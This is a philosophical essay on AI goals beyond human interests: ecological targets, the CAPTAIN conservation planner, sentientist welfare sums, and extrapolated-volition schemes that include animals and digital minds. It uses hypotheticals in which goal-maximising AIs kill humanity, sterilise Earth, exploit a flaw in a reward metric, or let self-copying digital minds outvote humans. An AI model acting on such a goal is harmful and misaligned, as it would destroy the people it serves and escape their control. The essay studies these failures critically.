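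Planetary boundaries are global limits on such things as climate change, loss of fresh water and fertiliser pollution. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that people have crossed seven of the nine. They propose using the boundaries, together with minimum standards for human wellbeing, to guide the development of AI. The AI would aim to meet all these conditions without pushing any to an extreme. They argue that a disaster is harder to imagine with this aim than with an aim of endless economic growth.

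With limits, the AI gains nothing by going further than they require, and it cannot make up for failing to meet one by doing well on another. But seven of the nine boundaries have already been crossed, so the AI would start with an enormous task. If it had only the ecological limits to meet, the quickest way to meet them might be to shut down farms and power stations. The minimum standards for people would rule that out, but they come from concern for humans rather than from ecocentrism. The boundaries themselves also describe conditions that are safe for human civilisation. They are too broad to protect particular places, since an AI could respect all nine and still drain the Michigan wetlands.

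### An AI that chooses nature reserves

An AI that pursues an ecological goal already exists, although it only gives advice. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes CAPTAIN, a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose land for protection.

CAPTAIN learns in a simulated landscape divided into cells, each with its own species, climate, level of human disturbance and price. At each step, a virtual policymaker surveys the wildlife and spends part of a limited budget on protecting an area, which reduces disturbance there. Plants and animals then die, reproduce and spread, while the climate changes and disturbance grows elsewhere. The reward is the total value of the surviving species, with each species' value set by the designers.

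A small neural network makes the choices. To train it, the software randomly changes the network, runs a whole simulation with each altered version and moves the network towards the changes that earned more reward. This requires thousands of simulated landscapes where the network can fail, which an AI in charge of the real biosphere would not have.

Silvestro and colleagues tested the trained network in 250 simulations. With a full survey at every step, it protected 26% more species on average than a policy that chose land at random. With simple species lists containing the kinds of mistakes volunteers make, it protected 24.9% more. The frequency of surveys mattered more than their accuracy, since a single perfect survey at the start gave an improvement of only 20%.

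CAPTAIN learned to pick areas that complemented one another rather than simply those with the most species, because two species-rich areas may contain the same species. In a test with real data on 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, it had to protect at least 10% of every species' range on a limited budget. It succeeded in 68% of runs, while Marxan, the most widely used planning software, succeeded in at most 2%.

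The choice of reward made a large difference. When Silvestro and colleagues rewarded CAPTAIN for saving commercially valuable species, such as timber trees, it reduced species losses by only 10.9% compared with random choice. When they rewarded it for the total area protected, it bought the cheapest cells and protected 27.6% more of them than random choice, but lost 13.6% more species. Governments have long set conservation targets by area, including a current one to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030. A planner that optimised for such a target could lose more species than one that chose land at random.

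In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) apply CAPTAIN to restoring damaged land. They note that a recent list contains more than 570 measures of biodiversity, and they compare one based on extinction risk with carbon storage. In the Atlantic Forest of South America, the land that CAPTAIN chose for carbon overlapped by only 34.5% with the land it chose for biodiversity. The carbon plan left 42 to 55 tree and shrub species unprotected, compared with 2 to 8 under the biodiversity plan.

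In 100 simulations, 30% of species became less threatened when the reward ignored biodiversity. This rose to more than 70% when the designers moved a fifth of the weight on carbon to biodiversity. Giving even a little weight to what a goal omitted may therefore improve it a lot, but designers can do this only if they know what they have omitted.

The effect of the biodiversity reward also depends heavily on how it counts extinct species. CAPTAIN sorts species into five categories of risk and gives the maximum score for any empty category. Extinct species stay in the most threatened category. If the designers had removed them from the list instead, CAPTAIN could have emptied that category by letting the species in it go extinct.

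In *Beyond Expected Value* (November 2026), Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues tested new versions of the program on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand. In their simulation, 60 species ended up critically endangered and 12 endangered without protection. With the new versions, five or six were critically endangered and at most two endangered. Most of the improvement came from letting the program choose 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000, although the researchers had expected it to come from a better training method. They intend such tools to inform human decision-makers, not to protect land without human approval.

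One reason for this caution is that a map of cells leaves out the people who live there. Governments created some early nature reserves by forcing communities off their land, so Regan's charge has a precedent. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, CAPTAIN's developers propose adding local people's views to its reward. Residents could mark hunting grounds or sacred sites, or choose between plans. A number, α, would set how much their views count relative to the ecological goal, and at zero they would not count. When groups disagree, the program would look for the plan that is best for whichever group benefits least. This would turn CAPTAIN's purely ecological goal into a compromise with human wishes, but Silvestro and colleagues have not yet tried it with real communities.

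### Which past state is the healthy one?

CAPTAIN's carbon reward measures how much of the lost carbon a plan would restore. This depends on how much carbon the land would hold in its "natural state", without any human disturbance. The designers of a simulation know that amount because they created the landscape, but for a real forest, someone has to decide what its natural state was and then estimate the carbon it would hold.

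People tend to judge an ecosystem's health against a recent baseline. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so the standard falls as stocks decline. An AI that treated today's ecosystems as healthy would make the same mistake permanently, and would protect drained farmland as much as an ancient marsh.

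An earlier date can be worse. An AI told to restore New Zealand to its state before people arrived, about 750 years ago, would have to remove every sheep and every person. It still could not bring back the moa, the giant birds that the first settlers hunted to extinction. The natural state may also be poorer in some ways. Prehistoric farmers created much of Britain's lowland heath by clearing forest, and rare lizards and snakes that now live there would lose their habitat if the trees returned.

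A changing climate makes any fixed baseline date harder to defend. The trees that grew on a hillside in 1750 may not survive there in 2100, so an AI that tried to restore them could have to keep replanting them as they died.

Designers could avoid choosing a date by defining health as an ability, as Leopold did when he called it "the capacity of the land for self-renewal". But damaged ecosystems can renew themselves too. When fertiliser washes into a shallow lake, algae can turn the water green and kill the plants on the bottom. The lake may stay green for years after the pollution stops, because no roots hold the mud in place. An AI that valued stability could prefer this lake to a clear one that was easier to disturb.

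Stability also fits poorly with what ecologists have learned since Leopold's time. Longleaf pine forests, for example, need regular fires to keep other trees from crowding out the pines. Callicott therefore rewrote the maxim to say that an action is right when it tends to disturb the biotic community "only at normal spatial and temporal scales". This allows fires and storms but rules out the present rate of extinction, which is far above normal. It is probably the most measurable form of the land ethic, but a machine would still need a set period over which to judge what is normal, since even asteroid impacts are normal over a hundred million years.

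A human-centred AI could ask the people of Indiana whether they would rather have a mint field or the old Grand Kankakee Marsh. An ecocentrist AI could not settle the matter that way, because ecocentrism holds that the land's value does not depend on what people prefer. It could study the land to learn what grew there in 1800 and what might grow there again, but it could not learn from this whether the land ought to be a field or a marsh.

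## Could an AI be told to maximise the welfare of sentient beings?

To choose between a mint field and a marsh on land in Indiana, a sentientist AI would compare how people, cranes and frogs would fare under each plan and pick the one that left them better off overall. It would not have to decide what the land itself ought to be. Individual cranes are also much easier to tell apart than ecosystems. But nobody can observe a crane's feelings directly, and a powerful AI could create minds unlike any that people have had to judge.

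In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer developed the idea in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. A stone has no interest in avoiding a kick because it cannot suffer, whereas a mouse does. Bentham and Singer are both utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they produce, so their version of sentientism looks like something a machine could maximise. Other sentientists hold that sentient beings have rights.

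### Is feeling what matters?

The activist Richard Ryder introduced the word "sentientism" for concern with all conscious beings, but he also described pain and pleasure as the two poles of consciousness. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, argues that a being could be conscious without any of its experiences feeling good or bad. He calls such imaginary beings Vulcans, after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. They see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and concludes that a being can matter morally without the capacity for pleasure or suffering.

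He supports this by considering people with very faint feelings. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if the small step from faint feelings to none made an enormous moral difference. If they matter less, then unemotional people alive today matter less than other people, which Chalmers finds obviously false. An AI told to maximise pleasure minus pain would give a Vulcan's life no value, so it would replace a planet of Vulcan scientists with one contented mouse.

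*Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) imagines Artemis, who might be a robot and who reasons well and directs her own life but has no emotions. Mogensen argues that nothing can be good or bad for her, because what is good for someone must be able to move them in some way. Yet he thinks others should respect her right to run her own life. A sum of welfare cannot include Artemis, so an AI's designers, if they agreed with Mogensen, would need a separate rule against interfering with agents like her.

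The philosopher François Kammerer doubts that consciousness deserves its central place in ethics. He argues that if the mind is purely physical, introspection misleads people about their own experience, which undermines their certainty that pain is bad because of how it feels. He prefers to say that an animal's pain matters because the animal wants it to stop. An AI might find desires easier to detect than feelings. But Kammerer thinks desires come in degrees, and the simplest kind may occur even in bacteria, so an AI that added up desires could face the same problem as one that added up living things.

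### Which beings can feel?

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that if the evidence makes it a realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk without waiting for certainty. He would have panels of ordinary citizens decide what is proportionate. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, similarly says it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness in decisions that affect an animal. It says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects.

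This is useful advice for a government that regulates how restaurants kill crabs. It identifies which animals deserve attention, but not how much they should get when their interests conflict with those of others. An AI that maximised total welfare would need a probability that each kind of being is sentient.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, estimated the probability that several systems are conscious. Their model combines 13 views of consciousness, from theories in neuroscience to the informal view that conscious systems are those that seem like people. It uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system keeps an internal model of itself, and experts estimated how likely each system was to have them. The model gave every system the same starting probability of one in six, then adjusted it based on the indicators. The likelihood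 ratio in the table is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is conscious than if it is not.

| System | Probability of consciousness | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 4.6 |
| Language models from 2024 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.006 | 0.05 |

Shiller and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities literally, because the starting probability of one in six was arbitrary. By Bayes' rule, the final odds equal the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is 0.43 for the language models, so starting odds of 1 to 5 become 0.43 to 5, a probability of about 8%. A starting probability of one half would give about 30%, and nine tenths would give about 79%. An AI could therefore give the same language models about ten times as much weight depending on its starting probability, which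 no evidence settles.

The choice of theory matters just as much. The probability for language models was 0.57 on the view that consciousness depends on complex thinking, but 0.02 on the view that it depends on resemblance to living brains. Chickens scored high on the second view and lower on the first. The evidence is also thin, since only two experts assessed chickens, and dated, since the language models of late 2026 can do far more than those of 2024.

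### How much does an ant count?

The AI would also need to know how strongly each kind of being feels. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares the possible intensity of pleasure and pain in 11 farmed species with that in humans. The middle estimate for a chicken is 0.332, meaning that the distance between a chicken's best and worst feelings is about a third of a human's, but the range of uncertainty for that estimate runs from 0.002 to 0.869, a factor of more than 400. The middle estimate for shrimp was 0.031, while a later book from the same project gives an average of 0.27, almost nine times as high. All these figures are based on the assumptions that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and that the worst pain is as intense as the best pleasure.

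A welfare range indicates how much an animal could feel, not how well its life is going. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3, while the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave them −8. An AI would have a reason to build more of these farms if it relied on Norwood's score, and to close them all if it relied on Shields's.

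With these estimates, an AI could calculate a group's claim on its attention as number × probability of sentience × weight. For 8 billion humans, each with a probability and a weight of 1, the result is 8 billion. A 2022 study estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* puts the chance that ants are sentient at 0.3 on average, ranging from 0.032 to 0.58.

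Nobody knows how much weight an ant's welfare should have. Designers might guess a hundredth of a human's, or they might compare neuron counts. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, which gives a weight of roughly three millionths.

| Probability that ants are sentient | Weight of one ant | Total for ants | Compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 60 trillion | 7,500 times as much |
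| 0.3 | 0.000003 | 18 billion | more than twice as much |
| 0.032 | 0.000003 | 1.9 billion | about a quarter as much |

The inputs in every row are defensible, yet an AI using the first row would devote itself almost entirely to ants, and one using the last would put humans first. If the sum is extended to all insects, commonly estimated at 10 quintillion, and they are all like ants, even the last row's inputs give them 120 times as much weight as humanity.

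More research might narrow the range for the probability, but the weight depends partly on philosophy. Counting neurons assumes that twice as many neurons can produce twice as much feeling, and no experiment has shown how to test that. An AI concerned only with humans also has to compare people's feelings, but it could treat everyone as having the same capacity to feel without being wrong by a factor of thousands.

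### A formula for consciousness

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory measures consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). Tononi and Koch (2014) argue in *Consciousness* that consciousness comes in degrees and that even some very simple systems may have a little. Roughly, to calculate Φ, a researcher divides a system into two parts and measures how much each part's next state depends on the other part. The researcher repeats this for every possible division and uses the one across which the parts affect each other least, after adjusting for their size. Φ is zero if the system can be divided into two parts that don't affect each other.

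The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested the formula on something nobody thinks is conscious. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, describes a machine that takes a list of n numbers and multiplies it by a fixed table of other numbers. CD and DVD players do similar arithmetic to correct errors. Because the outputs depend so widely on the inputs, the machine scores

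Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

where p is how many values each number can take. Doubling the length of the list doubles the score, so there is no upper limit. Aaronson argues that with a list of about 100 trillion numbers, which existing computers could handle, the machine would exceed any plausible score for a human brain. According to the theory, such machines could be "unboundedly more conscious than humans are".

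Tononi accepted the conclusion. In a reply quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he says that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is a basic electronic component that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. By Aaronson's reckoning, the grid's score grows with the square root of the number of gates, so four times as many gates would double the score. Gates arranged in a single line would score almost nothing, however long the line.

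Tononi points out that people once thought it common sense that the Sun goes round the Earth. He would instead judge the theory by facts about the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. The theory can explain this, because the cerebellum's modules have few direct connections with one another. Aaronson replies that Tononi cannot treat it as obvious that the cerebellum lacks consciousness while refusing to treat it as obvious that the grid does. He compares the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice, which people would replace rather than believe.

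An AI that maximised Φ would cover the planet with circuits whether Aaronson or Tononi is right. If Aaronson is right, it would destroy every sentient being to make room for machines that feel nothing. If Tononi is right, it would create an immense amount of consciousness, but Φ doesn't measure whether experience is pleasant, only how much of it there is. Tononi and Koch believe that a digital computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. An AI that disagreed with them might fill the world with simulated people who seemed blissful, and nobody could easily check whether they felt anything.

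Other theories share this weakness. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious. A long checklist like the one used by Shiller and colleagues is harder to exploit than a single number. But an AI could build systems that need few resources and are designed to satisfy the checklist, much as language models trained on human writing can already describe feelings they may not have.

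### Tiny minds and super-beneficiaries

Even if the AI could measure welfare perfectly, the outcome would depend on how it combined the welfare of different beings. Suppose it has enough resources to support only one of three populations: 1,000 humans with a welfare of 80 each, 10 million tiny digital minds with a welfare of 1 each, or 100 ecstatic digital minds with a welfare of 10,000 each.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total above a threshold of 5 |
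|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 80,000 | 80 | 75,000 |
| 10 million tiny minds | 10,000,000 | 1 | −40,000,000 |
| 100 ecstatic minds | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 999,500 |

An AI that maximised total welfare would choose the tiny minds. With no limit on its power, it would keep turning matter into whichever minimal mind produced the most pleasure per unit of energy. Total welfare has all the features that made the cobra bounty easy to abuse.

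Maximising average welfare would avoid the tiny minds, but the AI could raise the average by painlessly killing everyone below it, and could repeat this until only the happiest being was left. A threshold view subtracts a fixed amount, here 5, from each being's welfare before adding up the results. This also rules out the tiny minds, but it implies that a mildly contented mouse with a welfare of 3 makes the world worse by existing. On both views the AI would prefer the ecstatic minds to the humans.

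Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. To maximise total welfare, an AI should create many small minds if doubling a mind's size less than doubles its welfare, and a few giant ones if it more than doubles it. Human-sized minds would be best only if ours happened to be the most efficient size, and Shulman and Bostrom see little reason to expect that.

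They describe several ways in which digital minds could have more welfare than people. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could have a thousand years of experience in one year. Its pleasures might also be stronger. Evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable gain. Engineers would not have to build that imbalance into digital minds.

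A different theory of welfare would not solve the problem. Some philosophers think that a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied. But an AI could create minds whose strongest wish was easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone press a particular red button once. Some versions of this theory exclude silly preferences, but designers could give digital minds sensible ones that are just as easy to satisfy in virtual reality. Other philosophers think that welfare consists of several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Digital minds could have more of these too. Their friendships could be deeper and last for thousands of years, and they could pursue projects without getting bored.

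Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out, unless people were still useful to them. An AI that maximised only human happiness would at least have to keep making humans, even if it ran their minds on computers.

### If only suffering counts

Negative utilitarians think that the only moral aim is to minimise suffering. An AI with this goal would have no reason to create blissful minds. Its ideal would be a world with no suffering at all, so even a paradise in which people had an occasional mild headache would fall short. The surest way to reach that ideal and stay there is to make certain that nothing can ever feel again. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would require anyone who could painlessly kill everyone to do so.

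Knutsson calls this the world destruction argument, and replies that ordinary utilitarianism would also require killing everyone, even in a paradise without suffering, if the killer could replace them with beings who had slightly more welfare in total. He finds this worse, because killing to prevent suffering, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, seems less objectionable than killing to make room for someone happier. The comparison with the vet is weaker in a happy world, where most victims would not regard their deaths as a mercy. Still, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* reports that Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts against the classical theory.

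Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would minimise suffering. Sentient life might evolve again, and humanity, had it survived, might have reduced suffering among wild animals or on other planets. Using AI for this would be especially risky, because an AI that destroyed humanity might then spread through space and create far more beings that suffer. He suggests that an AI with ordinary utilitarian values might kill people without malice, either to use their bodies as raw material or because they could interfere with its plans. But he thinks a careful, peaceful approach to building AI is plausibly best for ordinary utilitarians too.

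These practical considerations offer limited reassurance, because they depend on what the AI can do. A negative utilitarian AI with little power would have good reasons to cooperate with people, but one that could reliably sterilise the Earth and then switch itself off would have lost most of those reasons.

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to change the theory instead. He replaces suffering with the frustration of needs, including the needs to avoid suffering and to control one's own life. Killing people who want to live would frustrate their need for control. When reducing one being's frustration would increase another's, he calls for further moral analysis rather than a calculation. This makes the theory safer for a person to follow, but it leaves an AI without an instruction in the cases where the AI might do the most harm.

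### What rights would and would not protect

A sentientist who believes in rights can reject the worst of these outcomes directly. If every sentient being has a right not to be killed, an AI may not turn people into tiny blissful minds, however much welfare that would produce, or painlessly end all life to prevent suffering.

But rights against violence would not guarantee people enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone a basic income. If digital minds can copy themselves in minutes and have the same right to the payment, an equal share would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. Digital voters could also outnumber human ones and rewrite the laws on property. To prevent this, governments would have to favour humans or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on reproduction could be fair, because people would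 probably accept similar ones if humans could have a baby every few minutes.

Another reply is that morality concerns the happiness of existing beings and doesn't require creating more happy ones. An AI that accepted this would have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, although it would have to consider the welfare of any that someone else had made. In its strict form, the view also gives the present generation no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. A milder version would give existing beings extra weight but still count future ones.

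Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that would give 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. This would be about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who cares only about total welfare. It might also be more than 90% as good as possible for ordinary people, because the economy could be so much larger that a ten-thousandth of it would make everyone rich. An AI that strictly maximised total welfare would still take the last 0.01%. Designers would have to give it some other reason to leave humans their share, such as doubt about whether its theory of value is correct.

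The humans would then depend indefinitely on the goodwill of minds that vastly outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the arrangement. They acknowledge that this raises its own moral problem, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to agree with them.

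## Could an AI act on what all sentient beings would want?

An AI that maximises welfare needs a formula for welfare, and the simple formulas have results that hardly anyone would choose. Designers could instead tell the AI to work out what sentient beings would want if they thought carefully, and act on it. They would still have to decide whose wishes count, though not what makes a life go well.

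### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. To extrapolate it further, an AI would predict what Fred would want if he also had longer to think and were more like the person he wishes he were.

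Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, an AI would act on what all of humanity would want. The AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would change as they learned more and influenced one another, and act where the results agreed. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they do not want an AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the killing and not interfere with the choice of toppings. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky suggests that stopping something should take less agreement than making it happen.

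Yudkowsky proposed CEV because he did not trust anyone's present values, including his own. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page that sets out his views, says that an AI programmed with the ancient Greeks' values would have promoted glorious deaths in battle. An AI that followed the Greeks' extrapolated wishes might have avoided that mistake. CEV might also correct modern mistakes about animals. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that people may one day regard as crimes.

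The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky limits it to living humans, including infants and people who have never heard of AI. He wants a rule that people could accept in advance instead of fighting over who controls the AI, and giving everyone alive an equal say is a simple one. The dead and non-human animals have no say at the start. The AI could later give chimpanzees citizenship if the extrapolated wishes of living humans favoured it.

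### Opening the base to every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) proposes sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, or SCEV. The AI would aim to fulfil what all the sentient beings it could affect, present and future, would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. These beings would include farm animals, wild animals and any digital minds that can feel, as well as humans.

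Moret compares CEV with two proposals that almost everyone would reject. One extrapolates only the wishes of men, and the other only those of the CEO of the company that builds the AI. Men might decide, after ideal reflection, to treat women's interests as equal to their own. But women would have good reason not to rely on this, since their interests would count only as far as men cared about them. Under CEV, animals would be in the same position relative to humans.

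The comparison assumes that animals are moral patients, so it will not persuade anyone who denies this. But it weakens a common defence of CEV, that if animals matter, humans will realise it on reflection. The same defence would allow men to decide on behalf of women. A defender of CEV needs some other difference between women and squirrels. One candidate is that women can object to the project and refuse to cooperate, but infants cannot do that either, and Yudkowsky includes them.

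If humans would choose on reflection to give animals a say, CEV would already give them one. SCEV therefore makes a difference only if well-informed, thoughtful humans would still refuse, and in that case its designers would be overruling them.

### The argument from astronomical suffering

Moret's more urgent argument is about s-risks, which *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Moret argues that CEV has a non-negligible chance of leading to such suffering, and that it would be so bad that even a small chance of it matters a great deal.

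He expects people to care less about animals and digital minds than about other humans, even on reflection, and points to factory farming as evidence. An AI serving people who cared little about animals or digital minds could cause vast suffering. It might fill other planets with wild animals because people enjoy nature, or let microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft eventually evolve into animals. It might run detailed simulations of history that include simulated farms. It might also build its own software out of small programs that can suffer, much as evolution produced animals that feel pain because pain guides behaviour.

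Non-humans are also easier to harm on this scale. Copying a digital mind takes few resources. Wild animals breed without supervision, whereas anyone who wanted to keep billions of humans in misery would have to stop them from escaping, improving their lives or refusing to have children. Humans can also say they are suffering, while a strange digital mind might suffer without anyone noticing.

Yudkowsky replies that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else. On Arbital, he argues that even a small minority with strong objections should therefore be able to prevent such harm. Factory farming may be weak evidence of how people would treat animals if meat did not have to come from them. But Yudkowsky does not rule out the outcome that worries Moret. In 2004 he called it a real possibility that a selfish majority would let anyone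 with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them.

Arbital describes a safeguard against this, in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could veto the result. The AI would then try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes vetoed the second result too, the AI would shut down. This safeguard would give digital minds some protection under CEV if the contributors cared about them.

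### How small a chance of feeling is enough?

Nobody knows exactly which beings are sentient, so Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. He argues that, other things being equal, some chance of harming someone is worse than none.

But each new member reduces the influence of the rest. If every member had an equal say, ants would have 2.5 million votes for each human vote. The philosopher Jeff Sebo suggests multiplying the value of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. Ants would still outvote people unless the AI also counted an ant's wishes as far weaker than a person's.

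SCEV would not necessarily sacrifice people to ants, because the AI looks for outcomes where their wishes agree, and a rich enough world might have room for both. Making room for both becomes harder if the ants' extrapolated wishes have no limit. The resources that support one human could support millions of ants, so an AI that simply added up wishes might favor the ants.

Weak wishes can also decide the outcome if enough beings hold them. Suppose the AI discovers a civilisation of a trillion trillion aliens, each of whom would slightly prefer that humans did not exist, though perhaps not enough to act on it. Even if a human's wish to live is a billion times as strong as one alien's dislike, the aliens' total is still more than 100,000 times humanity's. The aliens might lose this dislike on reflection, or the AI might give strong objections a veto. But if the aliens kept the dislike and the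 AI simply added up everyone's wishes, it would kill everyone on Earth.

### Beings who do not exist yet

An AI can change who exists, so SCEV needs a rule for future beings. Moret rejects the obvious rule of choosing the action that would best satisfy everyone who exists afterwards. Under that rule, the AI could ignore existing beings and create vast numbers of digital minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy.

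Suppose ten beings exist, and the AI can either satisfy 80% of each one's wishes, for a score of 0.8 per being, or ignore them and create 1,000 minds that want almost nothing and are perfectly satisfied.

| What the AI does | Average score of everyone who exists afterwards | Average score of the ten who existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the ten | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ignores them and creates 1,000 easily pleased minds | 0.99 | 0 |

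In the second row, 1,000 satisfied minds and ten ignored ones average 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 0.99. An AI that scored everyone who exists afterwards would therefore ignore the ten.

Under Moret's rule, the AI always does what would best fulfil the extrapolated wishes of those who exist at that moment. Creating the 1,000 minds scores nothing unless the ten want it. If new beings do come into existence, they join the base at once, and the AI counts their wishes in its next decision. Killing the ten to make room for others would score badly, because the ten exist when the AI makes the choice and their wishes therefore count.

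Moret thinks this would make s-risks from the AI's own actions almost impossible. Humans might still want to fill another planet with wild animals, but as soon as the animals existed, their extremely strong wish not to suffer would count. How well this works depends partly on how quickly the AI updates the base, since a fast digital mind could experience years of suffering in a single day.

### Voters who can copy themselves

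Now suppose that nine of the ten beings are human and one is a digital mind that can copy itself. If it made 90 copies, digital minds would have 91 of the 100 votes. Under Moret's rule, the AI would have no reason to help it do this, because the nine humans can foresee that the copying would reduce their influence. Because the extrapolated wishes reflect how SCEV works, Moret expects them not to favour creating masses of minds whose wishes would then outweigh everyone else's.

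The rule works less well if the minds that can copy themselves already have a majority. With six digital minds and four humans, the six might want to make 15 copies each. The humans' share of the vote would then fall from 40% to 4%, and a narrow majority would have gained almost complete control under the rule. Humans could also lose control even with a majority, if they disagreed about whether to forbid copying or allowed it in return for something they wanted immediately. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act only where wishes agree, so if wishes about copying conflicted, the AI might not stop a digital mind from copying itself and might later have to count the copies.

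Designers could give a mind and all its copies one shared vote. But the copies would have different experiences and gradually become different individuals, and Moret's case for including every sentient being would then apply to each.

A majority might also change the rule that admits new beings. Yudkowsky intended CEV to be able to rewrite its own procedure, and he worried that selfish people might use this to exclude everyone else. Under SCEV, existing members who wanted to create simulated animals for entertainment could first have the AI change its goal so that the animals never joined the base. To prevent this, designers would have to stop any majority from changing the rule, even though CEV was meant to let people correct its designers' decisions.

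### What would a squirrel want?

A squirrel that has forgotten where it buried a nut is in much the same position as Fred. If it knew where the nut was, it would dig there. Moret argues that every sentient being has at least this kind of wish, because they all want to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. He admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after much more extrapolation, and that the result might be strange.

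Yudkowsky describes two measures that help explain why. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the being as it is now. A person may come to accept a surprising conclusion after years of education, but nobody can explain a view about the future of the planet to a squirrel. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Designers could expand a squirrel's mind in many ways, such as adding language before or after a sense of fairness, and each might produce different wishes. People's own wishes to be wiser or kinder give the extrapolation some direction, but a squirrel probably has no opinion about what it should become.

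Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with human infants. The plan for a baby to become an adult is in its genes and its parents' minds, not in its own thoughts. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might arrive at a "super-infant", a very intelligent being that never became a human adult. A squirrel's genes and parents don't provide any plan for becoming a being that can reason about politics.

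Moret replies that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so the AI has to add abilities that the being lacks in both cases. That is true, but a person can usually follow at least the first few steps of the extrapolation and say whether they seem right, while a squirrel can only show by its behaviour whether it likes the outcome.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that CEV would in effect replace people with enhanced versions of themselves. Moret replies that the AI would change only its models of minds, so the real squirrel would stay as it is. This protects the squirrel but does not establish that the model represents what it would want. Moret lists conditions for an enhanced being to remain the same individual, including that it changes gradually and keeps its memories and many of its basic desires. Designers could apply a similar test to the model.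 A model that kept the squirrel's appetites and fears could plausibly represent its wishes about food and predators. Any views the model had on voting systems would come mostly from what its designers had added.

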